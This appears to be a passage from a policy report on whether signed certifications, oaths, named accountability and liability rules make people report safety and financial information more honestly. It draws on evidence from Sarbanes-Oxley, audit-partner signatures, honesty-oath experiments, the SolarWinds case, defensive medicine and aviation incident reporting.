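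The department has penalized companies for certificates it considered false. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million in a case over several data breaches. The department found that the company had wrongly certified its compliance. In 2022 Robinhood's cryptocurrency business agreed to pay $30 million over a wider set of failures, including improper certifications. Both cases came before the two-signature rule. The department does not appear to have publicly penalized an individual for signing a false cybersecurity certificate.

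### The communications regulator's certificate on customer data

Telephone companies keep records of whom their customers call, when and for how long. In 2007, after data brokers had tricked companies into handing over these records, the Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules on protecting them. The rules require an officer of each company to file a certificate every year.

The officer must state from personal knowledge that the company has operating procedures "adequate to ensure compliance" with the rules. The company must attach an explanation of how those procedures ensure that it is or is not in compliance, and must summarize customers' complaints about unauthorized access to their records.

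The officer who signs this certificate cannot rely only on what colleagues told her, but she vouches for the company's procedures rather than for what employees actually did. She could truthfully certify that the company had a procedure against releasing call records even if employees had released thousands of them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, officers vouch for the financial figures themselves, but only as far as they know.

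In 2009 the commission proposed fining hundreds of small carriers $20,000 each for not filing proper certificates. The fines were for companies rather than individuals, and mainly concerned missing paperwork. A regulator can find missing certificates by checking a list, but it has to investigate a company to find a false certificate. If it penalizes only missing certificates, companies learn to file on time rather than to check that what they file is true.

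| Certificate | Who signs | What they certify | Required basis | Who has faced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report is accurate and the controls work | Their knowledge, and an evaluation of the controls | Signers and companies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report complies with the law and is fair | None stated, but the crime requires knowledge | Signers |
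| Facebook order | Chief executive and compliance officers | The company complies with the order | Personal knowledge, sub-certifications and specified reports | No signer so far |
| New York cybersecurity rules | Top executive and security chief | The company complied last year, or did not | Sufficient data and documents | Companies |
| Communications rules | One officer | The company's procedures are adequate | Personal knowledge | Companies, mostly over missing certificates |

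### Facts, processes, compliance and predictions

The wording of a certificate affects how much assurance a signature gives. The company in the earlier example wants approval for an automatic braking system, and its car passed 33 of 40 test runs. An executive could certify any of four things about the system.

An executive could certify that the car stopped within 30 meters in 33 of 40 runs. An inspector with the test log can check this in an afternoon, and if it is false, prosecutors know which words to quote. But a company can choose which facts to certify. Unless the regulator asks for the total number of runs, the executive may truthfully certify 33 successes and not mention the failures.

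Alternatively, she could certify that the company followed a process, for example that a computer logged every run and someone outside the test team compared the report with the log. A senior executive can usually verify this more easily than the results. Certifying the process also gives her a reason to fix a bad one before anything goes wrong. But a company can follow its process perfectly and still submit a wrong figure, so a regulator that asks only about processes may learn little about the brakes.

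A certificate of compliance covers every requirement at once, but it mixes facts with interpretations of the law. If the agency requires "representative" tests, two honest engineers may disagree about whether 40 runs on dry roads comply. The executive will probably ask a lawyer, and the lawyer's opinion will make it harder to prove that she knew the certificate was false. The word "material", which the Facebook and New York certificates both use, leaves further room for argument. Compliance certificates work best when the rules are specific and signers can list exceptions on the form.

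The public most wants to hear that the braking system is safe, but that is a prediction, and predictions are the hardest kind of statement to enforce. Suppose 50 companies each sell a system with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident within a year. On average, one of the 50 will have an accident, even if all the executives were equally careful and honest when they certified their systems as safe. A law that punished that company's executive would punish bad luck, and other executives would refuse to sign or demand to be paid for the risk. If the law punishes only insincere predictions, prosecutors have to prove that the executive privately doubted what she signed.

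A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by asking an executive to certify the facts behind her prediction. She could state the company's estimated accident rate, the tests it used, the highest estimate from any of its analysts, and any unresolved safety objections. If the system later causes accidents at about the predicted rate, she has not lied. If she left out a much higher estimate that an analyst had emailed her, investigators can compare the email with her certificate.

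## Experiments and natural experiments on signing and naming

A signed certificate gives investigators something to compare with the evidence, mostly after a false statement has come to light. Researchers have studied whether signing makes people more truthful in the first place mainly by looking at company accounts, because thousands of companies publish them in a similar format and new laws have sometimes required executives or auditors to sign them from a known date. Psychologists have also tested signatures, oaths and other kinds of accountability in experiments. None of this research appears to cover engineers who report safety evidence to a regulator, so its relevance to them depends on how similar the situations are.

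### The 2002 order for sworn statements

On June 27, 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent financial reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of these companies was August 14. More than 95% of them met it, and the rest were bankrupt or had well-publicized accounting problems.

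If investors distrusted the accounts and believed the oaths, a company's share price should have risen when its executives swore to its accounts. Researchers test this by calculating an *abnormal return*, the part of a share's price change that the market's movement that day does not explain. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

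Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant price reaction among the 688 companies, either for those that certified or for those that did not. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said, according to Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*.

Banks may have been an exception. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2005), by Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 40 companies that owned banks and were subject to the order. On the day each one certified, its shares gained an average of only 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could easily have been chance. But the first two to certify, on July 31, gained more than 2%, and most of the others rose that day too, although they had not yet certified. Hirtle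 argues that once two banks had sworn to their accounts, investors expected the others to do the same. When she added together each bank's abnormal returns on July 31 and on its own certification day, the average gain was between 0.85% and 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

The result depends heavily on a single day, July 31, the day after Sarbanes-Oxley became law. However, the next 25 largest banking companies, which were not subject to the order, had no significant gain that day, and general good news for banks would probably have lifted their shares too. The gains were also larger at banks that outsiders would have found harder to assess, such as those whose credit ratings differed between agencies.

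Both studies could be right, because an average over 688 companies can hide a reaction among 40 of them. But researchers disagree even about the average reaction. In *CEO's/ CFO's swearing by the numbers*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) found positive abnormal returns on average for companies that certified by the deadline. The returns were higher for companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. According to Hirtle, Griffin and Lont found more volatile prices but no abnormal returns in *Taking the Oath*. The evidence suggests a small effect at most, concentrated among the companies investors had the most reason to doubt.

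Share prices also measure whether investors felt reassured, not whether the accounts became more accurate. All 40 banks certified, and Hirtle found that the key figures in their quarterly reports matched those already announced. The order may have made executives check the figures earlier, but the figures did not change when executives swore to them.

A safety regulator with its own inspectors and test data is like the investors who had already sorted the good companies from the bad, and it may learn little from a signature. A regulator that must rely on a company's own tests of a new product is closer to the banks' investors. A signature might reassure it more, but that reassurance would be harmful if the statement were false.

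### Accounting after Sarbanes-Oxley

Other researchers looked for changes in the accounts themselves. A company that wants to report $2 million more profit can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills, or it can change the business, for example by postponing $2 million of research. Accountants call the first *accrual-based earnings management* and the second *real earnings management*. With real earnings management, the accounts correctly report a decision that may harm the company.

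Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, studied 8,157 nonfinancial companies from 1987 to 2005. Because they could not observe manipulation directly, they estimated the normal gap between a company's profit and cash flow, given its industry, sales and equipment, and treated any deviation as a sign of accounting manipulation. To detect manipulation through actual business decisions, they looked for unusual levels of production, cash flow and spending on items such as research and advertising.

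Accounting manipulation rose until 2001 and fell significantly after Sarbanes-Oxley. Most of the fall was in adjustments that raised profits rather than lowered them. Manipulation through real business decisions increased significantly over the same period. The researchers found the same pattern among the companies most likely to have manipulated their results, which were those that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts.

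This suggests that executives who had to vouch for their accounts changed how they ran the business instead of adjusting the numbers. In safety testing, a manager who no longer dares to alter a failed braking test could similarly schedule all the tests on dry roads, or postpone the hardest one until after the report is due. The report would be accurate, but the regulator would know less about the brakes. A regulator can limit this by specifying the tests itself.

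Later studies cast doubt on the shift, though. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) tried to replicate the original study in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* They confirmed many of its conclusions but found that the trends depended on some analytical choices. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, found that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but that accounting manipulation later returned to its earlier level. It found an increase in real manipulation only after removing five variables describing companies' performance and strategy. If this later study is right, executives did not switch from one method to the other.

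Even a lasting improvement would be hard to attribute to signatures. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors, made companies assess their financial controls, raised criminal penalties and let the SEC recover executives' bonuses. Enron's collapse had made investors and auditors more suspicious. Cohen and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute the changes to the act alone. They also found that stock options, which give executives a reason to inflate profits, had reached as much as 45% of chief executives' pay in 2001. Since accounting manipulation was unusually high in 2000 and 2001, some of it might have disappeared without any new law.

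All US public companies came under the certification rule within weeks of each other, so researchers had no good comparison group of similar companies whose executives did not have to sign. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) instead examined companies that had included such certifications voluntarily, and found that they were less likely to inflate their profits. Executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so this finding does not show that signing made companies honest. A signature also no longer distinguishes honest companies from the rest once a law requires everyone to sign.

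### Naming the auditor

Auditors resemble safety engineers more closely than chief executives do. An auditor is an expert who makes uncertain judgments from incomplete evidence and reports them through a firm. Traditionally, only the firm's name appeared on the report, but several countries now require the *engagement partner*, the person in charge of the audit, to sign it or be named publicly.

Britain has required the audit partner's signature on the audit report for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and also compared them with companies in the US and other European countries. In the first year, British companies showed fewer signs of accounting manipulation, were less likely to just meet a profit target, and reported earnings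 that were more informative to investors. Auditors issued more *qualified* reports, which state reservations about the accounts, and charged higher fees.

The increase in qualified reports is the most relevant finding because it suggests that experts became more willing to state unfavorable judgments publicly. The higher fees are harder to interpret. Partners may have done more useful checking, done extra checking just to protect themselves, or charged more for the added risk.

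The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, considered a similar rule in 2009. It argued that signing would itself make partners feel more accountable, as it hoped executive certification had done for executives. Accounting firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits and carry out unnecessary procedures to protect themselves. As a compromise, the board has required firms since January 31, 2017 to name the partner in a separate form on its website, filed within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

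In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) first compared the same US companies before and after the rule took effect. Several measures of audit quality improved, and fees rose. Burke and colleagues had made a similar comparison and concluded that their results were consistent with the board's argument about accountability.

But audits might have been improving anyway. Suppose errors fall from 10 to 8 per hundred audits both at companies whose audit partners are newly named and at companies whose partners were already named. Then naming partners probably did not cause the improvement. Economists call this comparison of changes *difference-in-differences*.

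Cunningham and colleagues compared newly covered companies with two main groups: large companies that had already identified their partners in annual-meeting materials on their websites, and companies whose auditors had signed off in the seven months before the rule applied. On eight of nine measures of audit quality, the newly covered companies did not improve significantly more than the comparison groups. The exception was that they became quicker to recognize bad news in their earnings. Their fees rose about 4% more than at companies that had already identified their partners, but not significantly more than at the second group.

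| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where the partner's name appears | Signature on the audit report | Separate online form |
| Comparison companies | Companies in the US and other European countries | Companies that had already named partners; companies audited just before the rule |
| Audit quality in the first year | Better on four measures | No clear change on eight of nine measures |
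| Audit fees | Higher | About 4% higher against one group, no clear change against the other |

One possible reason for the difference is that signing a report feels more personal than having one's name appear in a database several weeks later. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large investors and had wanted the signature, took roughly this view. But the Netherlands also required partners to sign, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Blay and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality there. A signature alone does not seem to guarantee an improvement.

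Another explanation is that American partners already had strong reasons to be careful. The board could inspect their work and sanction them personally, and investors could sue. Britain did not allow class-action lawsuits, so its partners may have had more room to become more careful. This fits the economic prediction that personal liability has the most effect where existing deterrents are weakest.

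Timing may also explain part of the British improvement. The rule's first year came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict. Comparing British companies with foreign ones corrects for this only if the crisis affected both groups' auditors in the same way. A later study by Liu found no significant change in either kind of earnings manipulation after the signature rule among British companies that had narrowly met a profit target or forecast, according to *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*.

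Naming audit partners was also supposed to help investors judge the partners' records. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that the number of analysts following British companies rose after the signature rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. In the US, early research found no significant market reaction when the forms naming partners appeared, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

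The American result does not rule out a modest benefit. Cunningham and colleagues could exclude only effects larger than about a third of the standard deviation, which measures how much companies normally differ from one another. They also studied only the first year.

The auditor studies have mixed implications for safety reports. Naming engineers could make more difference than naming American audit partners, because most engineers face much less personal exposure. But an engineer works for the company whose product she is assessing, and a manager can delete her reservations before the regulator sees them, whereas an audit partner works for a separate firm and can put reservations in a report that the client has to publish. Naming the engineer would do little good unless she could also stop the company from changing her findings without her consent.

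### The signing-first experiments

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. They reasoned that a signature at the end comes too late, because the person has already lied and found a way to justify it. This was the best-known experimental result on signatures for almost a decade.

In one of the paper's experiments, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form like a tax return. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment, a car insurer asked customers to report their odometer readings. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage, because driving less could reduce their premiums. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 10% more miles, which the researchers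 interpreted as greater honesty.

The idea of signing first appealed to governments and companies because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. But in 2020 the original researchers and two others reported that they had not found the effect in five related experiments. They repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people, far more than the first time, and again found no benefit from signing first. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had very different odometer readings before the experiment began, which should not happen with random assignment.

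In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data, which had been published with the new results, were fabricated. The number of miles driven was spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The analysis did not establish who was responsible. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month, and in 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in one of the 2012 paper's laboratory experiments.

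Regulators therefore have no good reason to expect that moving a signature to the top of a form will make people more honest. The failed replications mainly compared two positions for a signature, though, so they do not show that signing is no better than not signing. The paper with the fabricated data carried five researchers' names, yet the fabrication went undetected for nine years. Outsiders discovered it only when they could examine the original data. This is a single case, but it suggests that access to a company's raw test data may protect a regulator better than another signature on the summary.

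### Honesty oaths

Taking an oath requires more than signing, because people have to promise specific conduct. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on whether oaths reduce dishonesty. It recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Forty-four researchers had proposed and selected 21 oaths, and each participant took one of them, or none, before playing.

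Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that people who took no oath evaded a little under a fifth of their tax. The other 11 oaths had no clear effect. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that neither experts nor the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer.

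This is much better evidence than the signing-first paper. If the groups were about equal in size, each had nearly 1,000 people. The 8.5-point result is probably a little too high, because it is the best of 21 and likely benefited from some luck. But chance alone would rarely produce ten significant results out of 21.

The results also conflict with the simplest economic model, in which people are honest only when they expect a penalty for lying. The oaths worked even though breaking one apparently carried no legal penalty in the game. Some of the benefit of an executive certification might therefore come from the promise rather than the threat of prison. Since the wording mattered and experts could not predict which wording would work, a regulator considering an oath should test several versions first.

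However, the players knew exactly how much they had earned, so anyone who underreported it was either cheating or careless. An engineer who estimates the failure rate of a new braking system may be wrong without lying. She also reports through other people, and the company gains more from a favorable report than she does, whereas the players gained only small amounts of money for themselves.

Suppose 20 of every 100 safety reports contain a serious error, five because someone lied and 15 because the writer never received the crucial fact. An oath that halved lying would prevent only two or three of the 20 errors. The Cruise paralegal would not have learned about the dragging by swearing to be honest, but might have by swearing to ask the engineers what the car had done.

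The researchers measured what people did soon after taking an oath, but a compliance officer who signs the same statement every quarter may stop noticing it. British firms said this had happened with their annual certificates.

### Accountability for process and for outcome

Psychologists have also studied how people think when they expect to justify their judgments to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most likely to consider the evidence carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

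Under other conditions, accountability can make judgment worse. People who know their audience's view tend to move toward it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that defend it. Accountable people can also give too much weight to irrelevant details, because they try to use all the information they have. This would help explain why a nervous manager might send a regulator a long report that isn't very informative.

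Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for process from accountability for outcomes. An engineer who tests brakes is accountable for process if she has to explain how she reached her conclusion, including which tests she chose, how she treated the failures and what else could explain them. She is accountable for outcomes if her superiors judge her by whether the brakes later fail. In the research Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, accountability for process generally led people to weigh evidence more evenly, while accountability for outcomes made them more likely to persist with a failing decision to justify having made it.

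A later experiment complicates this. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than 1,000 participants to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

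The forecasters could learn from their mistakes because many of their questions were settled during the tournament. An engineer who estimates a one-in-a-million chance of brake failure may never find out whether she was right, and even an accident would not prove her wrong. A regulator should therefore judge such estimates mainly by how she made them. For frequent events, such as the car braking for no reason, it could still compare her estimates with how often they happened.

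Executive certification may come too late. An executive who signs a finished report has usually already committed the company to its conclusions, so asking the executive to justify them may only produce better arguments for them. The research suggests it would be better to tell engineers before the tests begin that they will have to explain the results to the regulator.

It also matters whom an engineer expects to persuade. If her manager plainly wants the product approved, being more accountable to that manager could push her toward a favorable report. If she also answers directly to a regulator whose views she doesn't know, she has more reason to consider what could be wrong with her conclusion. But if she thinks the regulator will blame her for any accident, she can guess that it wants caution, and she may exaggerate the risks.

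Research on auditors gives some support to this last concern. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that greater accountability pressure can lead auditors to make more conservative judgments and carry out more procedures, which raises costs without necessarily making the audit more effective. They also cite a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore in which publicly named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than would be best. A safety regulator might welcome some extra caution, but it will struggle to tell which products are dangerous if every engineer describes every risk as serious.

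## Surveys and reporting records on defensive behavior

Corporate security chiefs, doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers can lose a license or a career by telling the truth, whereas the volunteers in experiments on oaths and accountability had little to lose. In surveys, many of these professionals say that fear of blame affects what they do and report. In medicine and aviation, researchers can compare some of the survey answers with records of what people did. The records also show defensive behavior, but less consistently.

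### The case against Timothy Brown

In December 2020 SolarWinds, whose network management software many businesses and government agencies use, disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products. On October 30, 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer (CISO), Timothy Brown. It was the first time the agency had brought intentional fraud charges over cybersecurity disclosures, according to *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, a memo by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting dismissal.

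The case concerned statements to investors rather than to a safety regulator. The most important was a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password rules and tight limits on who could access its systems. The SEC contrasted this with internal documents, including presentations in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. It also alleged that he had signed sub-certifications that senior executives relied on.

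On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims. He considered the company's other statements from before the attack too vague to mislead investors, and he rejected the claims about its announcements of the attack and its internal controls. But he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue and found that the SEC had adequately alleged Brown's mental state, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Engelmayer did not decide whether Brown had deceived anyone.

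The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, ended before the court decided the remaining claims. The two sides told the court on July 2, 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but on November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently instead. The SEC said it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The agreement to dismiss does not explain what had changed, as McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out.

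Industry leaders had feared that the SEC's approach would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Brown's frank warnings did become evidence against him, as Prasoon Goyal's 1996 inspection report had at Davis-Besse. But they were damaging because they contradicted what the company was telling the public. A security chief who wants to avoid Brown's position can either get the public statement corrected, which usually requires executives, lawyers and the marketing department to agree, or soften his internal warnings, which he can do alone.

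### What security chiefs say

Most of the evidence on how security chiefs have reacted to liability risk comes from companies that sell them products or advice. In *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, a poll of security leaders by the analyst firm Gartner, most respondents had taken training on legal liability. They also considered liability protections, which can include insurance and indemnification, important in choosing a new job, as economic theory would predict.

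Respondents most often protected themselves by clearly documenting how they responded to incidents. This does not refute the fear that they would write less, because security chiefs could easily keep more records of how well their teams handled attacks, which help them, and fewer lists of unfixed weaknesses, which may hurt them. A poll question about "documentation" alone would miss that change.

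In *Why Modern CISO Accountability is a Personal Liability*, a blog post for the software vendor Splunk, Wall warns security chiefs that how they document and report on security can affect what an opponent can obtain through discovery in a lawsuit. This warning could lead a careful reader to write more accurately or to write less.

Another vendor, BlackFog, reported in 2024 that 70% of the security leaders it surveyed said stories of personal liability had made them think worse of the role. About a third described the trend as a no-win situation, in which they could face trouble at work for reporting failures and prosecution for hiding them. In a survey Splunk published in 2025, 21% of security chiefs said someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored compliance rules. The 59% figure is probably too high,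 because respondents were predicting their own courage.

These surveys measure attitudes, and the vendors benefit if security chiefs are worried. No academic study appears to have compared security chiefs' internal documents from before and after the SolarWinds complaint, so the claim that the case made them write less, though plausible, remains untested.

Security chiefs may also misjudge the legal risk. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* reported in 2024 that Brown had beaten the charges, although the main fraud claim against him was still pending. Security Magazine was more careful, noting that the case against Joe Sullivan of Uber rested on active deceit rather than a mere failure to disclose. Security chiefs who read only that courts are punishing their peers for being hacked may start protecting themselves against a liability the law does not impose.

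### What doctors say and what they do

Medicine has the longest record of research on defensive behavior. In 2005 David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common, such as obstetrics and neurosurgery. Malpractice insurance in the state had become expensive and hard to get. Ninety-three percent of the doctors said they practiced defensive medicine, most often by ordering extra tests or referring patients to other doctors. Forty-two percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures.

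Many of these doctors wanted limits on lawsuits, which gave them a political reason to emphasize the problem. They were also describing their own motives, which can be hard to separate, since a doctor may order a scan out of concern about both a tumor and a lawsuit. Later researchers therefore looked at what doctors actually ordered.

In 2013 Emily Carrier and colleagues matched doctors' survey answers to insurance claims for patients with chest pain, headaches or back pain. Doctors who said they worried more about lawsuits tended to test more aggressively. However, the researchers found no consistent relationship between testing and measures of the actual legal risk in each state.

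Two other studies compared care under different liability rules. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina had made emergency doctors much harder to sue by requiring patients to prove gross negligence instead of ordinary carelessness. Daniel Waxman and colleagues found in 2014 that emergency doctors in those states did not order fewer advanced scans or admit fewer patients as a result, and that charges per visit fell in only one state, by about 4%. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. They reported in 2019 that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

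Fear of lawsuits seems to change medical care, but by much less than one might infer from the 93% figure. That figure counts doctors who ever act defensively, while the 5% measures how much their defensive acts add to spending, so both can be right. For legislators, the three-state study also suggests that raising the mental state a law requires may change little if honest people don't notice the change or don't believe in it.

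The comparison between medicine and safety reports has limits. Researchers can use bills to count unnecessary scans, but they have no record of a doubt that an engineer left out of a report. Medicine therefore provides better evidence about unnecessary actions than about omissions from written reports.

### Denmark's protection for people who report

Aviation provides evidence about people keeping quiet because pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, often including their own mistakes, and regulators count the reports. Denmark is the best-documented example of a country changing its law to encourage these reports.

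In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to disclose the contents of these reports. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level by 1998. Publicity alone therefore seems to have discouraged people from reporting, though press exposure could also have made prosecution more likely.

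Since August 2001, Danish law has made flight safety reporting compulsory and confidential, and has protected people from prosecution based on their own reports. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, people must report within 72 hours, and the law does not protect them after an accident or in cases of sabotage, gross negligence, or drug or alcohol abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined, and so can an official who reveals a reporter's identity. An employer may still retrain a controller or remove her from duty for safety, but not as punishment.

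The law also makes it risky to stay silent when someone else saw what happened. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if she reports it too.

Reports increased, but the size of the increase depends on which reports are counted. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, gives the largest increase, with Danish air traffic control receiving 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, explains that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The new rules required them to report many other things, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Reports of lost separation alone rose from about 15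 a year to between 40 and 50, roughly a threefold increase.

For pilots, the increase was smaller. Denmark told an international conference that flight safety reports had risen by more than 75% compared with the old voluntary system. Its paper, ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), credits the new system with a significant improvement. But reports under the old system had already fallen by half by 1998. If pilots filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 a year from 1998 until the new law, a 75% increase would bring the number to about 88, still below the 1996 level. Part of the increase may therefore have been a return to normal, though the public figures do not show whether reports had already partly recovered by 2001.

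Denmark also introduced immunity, confidentiality and a legal duty to report at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Air traffic control managers also briefed their staff extensively and set up a new department that told people what became of their reports. Simply learning that somebody would read their reports might have led some people to report more.

The increase lasted, with the regulator receiving about 3,700 reports a year on average between 2001 and early 2007. It used them to identify a problem with private aircraft entering runways without permission, and campaigned to stop this. Reports of these incidents fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Fewer pilots may have been making the mistake, or fewer may have been admitting it. The first explanation seems more likely because the total number of reports stayed high.

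### The prosecution of Dutch air traffic controllers

The best-known example of prosecution discouraging reports comes from the Netherlands. On December 10, 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a trainee controller cleared a Boeing 767 for takeoff while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The 767's pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time, and nobody was hurt. Investigators found several causes beyond the controllers' mistakes, including a newly installed control panel with ambiguous labels and an assistant who had no ground-radar screen.

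Two years later a prosecutor charged the trainee, his coach and the assistant with controlling air traffic in a dangerous manner. According to SKYbrary's account of the legal case, *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a judge fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each in August 2001 and acquitted the assistant. In 2002 an appeals court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

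Controllers' incident reports fell by half over the years of the proceedings. "We are still suffering because of it," Eric Kroese, the head of Dutch air traffic control, told Flight International, according to Moxon. The sanction was trivial, so other controllers were probably reacting to the ordeal of a criminal trial and the risk of a conviction, which is hard to reconcile with the simple economic model.

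The evidence for the fall in reporting is weaker than its fame suggests. The figure appears to come from a single organization, Dutch air traffic control, whose managers opposed the prosecution. Brüggen, who was its safety manager, and Smeitink (2014) described a narrower fall, in reports of serious incidents involving the organization itself, and wrote that reporting took about five years to recover. The scale on their chart of incidents caused by air traffic control ends at 45, so the drop may have been a couple of dozen reports. It could still be important, because controllers have the most to learn from those incidents.

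*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis by a former aviation police officer who had moved to Dutch air traffic control, found that both serious and less serious reports dipped in 2001. Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines that had been through judicial investigations after accidents, one of which had led to a prosecution, but neither had seen a fall in reports that it could link to the proceedings. One of the airlines had run a campaign to encourage reporting, which could have hidden a small effect.

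Houtman suggested that fear might spread more easily among controllers because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while pilots work with the same colleague throughout. A Eurocontrol official told Flight International that reports had not fallen across Europe as they had in the Netherlands, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new. Prosecution therefore seems able to discourage reporting among the people closest to it without much effect elsewhere.

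The Netherlands later limited such prosecutions. Since 2007 it has generally not prosecuted people for violations it learns of only through their own reports, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Even then, prosecutors cannot use the report as evidence against the person who filed it. Prosecutors also meet with the aviation industry four times a year to discuss difficult cases. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organization, credits these arrangements with restoring trust and writes that prosecutors have brought no case in commercial aviation for more than ten years. Reporting recovered at about the time the new rules began, so it is hard to tell whether the rules or the passing of time contributed more to the recovery.

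### Whether staff distinguish honest mistakes from lies

A court convicted the Dutch controllers of making a mistake at work, under a law that presumed they were to blame. They had not lied to anyone, so the Schiphol case provides little evidence of how people respond to laws against lying, such as section 1001.

The usual arguments against punishing mistakes apply poorly to lies. Hudson, a psychologist, argues that the threat of prosecution cannot prevent unintended errors. He would punish people, whatever the result, only for conduct they can recognize as unacceptable at the time, such as sabotage or working drunk. He does not list lying to an investigator, but it seems to fit, because someone who invents a test result knows they are doing it.

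A country can protect people who admit mistakes and still punish those who lie about them. New Zealand's aviation rules generally prevented officials from using mandatory reports in prosecutions, but made an exception for people who supplied false information, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Without that exception, a pilot could file a misleading report on time and claim protection for it. But the rules made another exception for people who had caused "unnecessary danger", and other laws punished carelessness. The regulator believed this was why many people in aviation still hesitated to report.

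People respond to false-statement laws as they understand them. Houtman described a conversation with a 28-year-old pilot who said she would tell the police everything if there were a collision. She was appalled to learn that her honest account could lead to her arrest. She had underestimated her legal risk, and others probably overestimate theirs. Houtman found that many aviation workers did not know their legal position at all.

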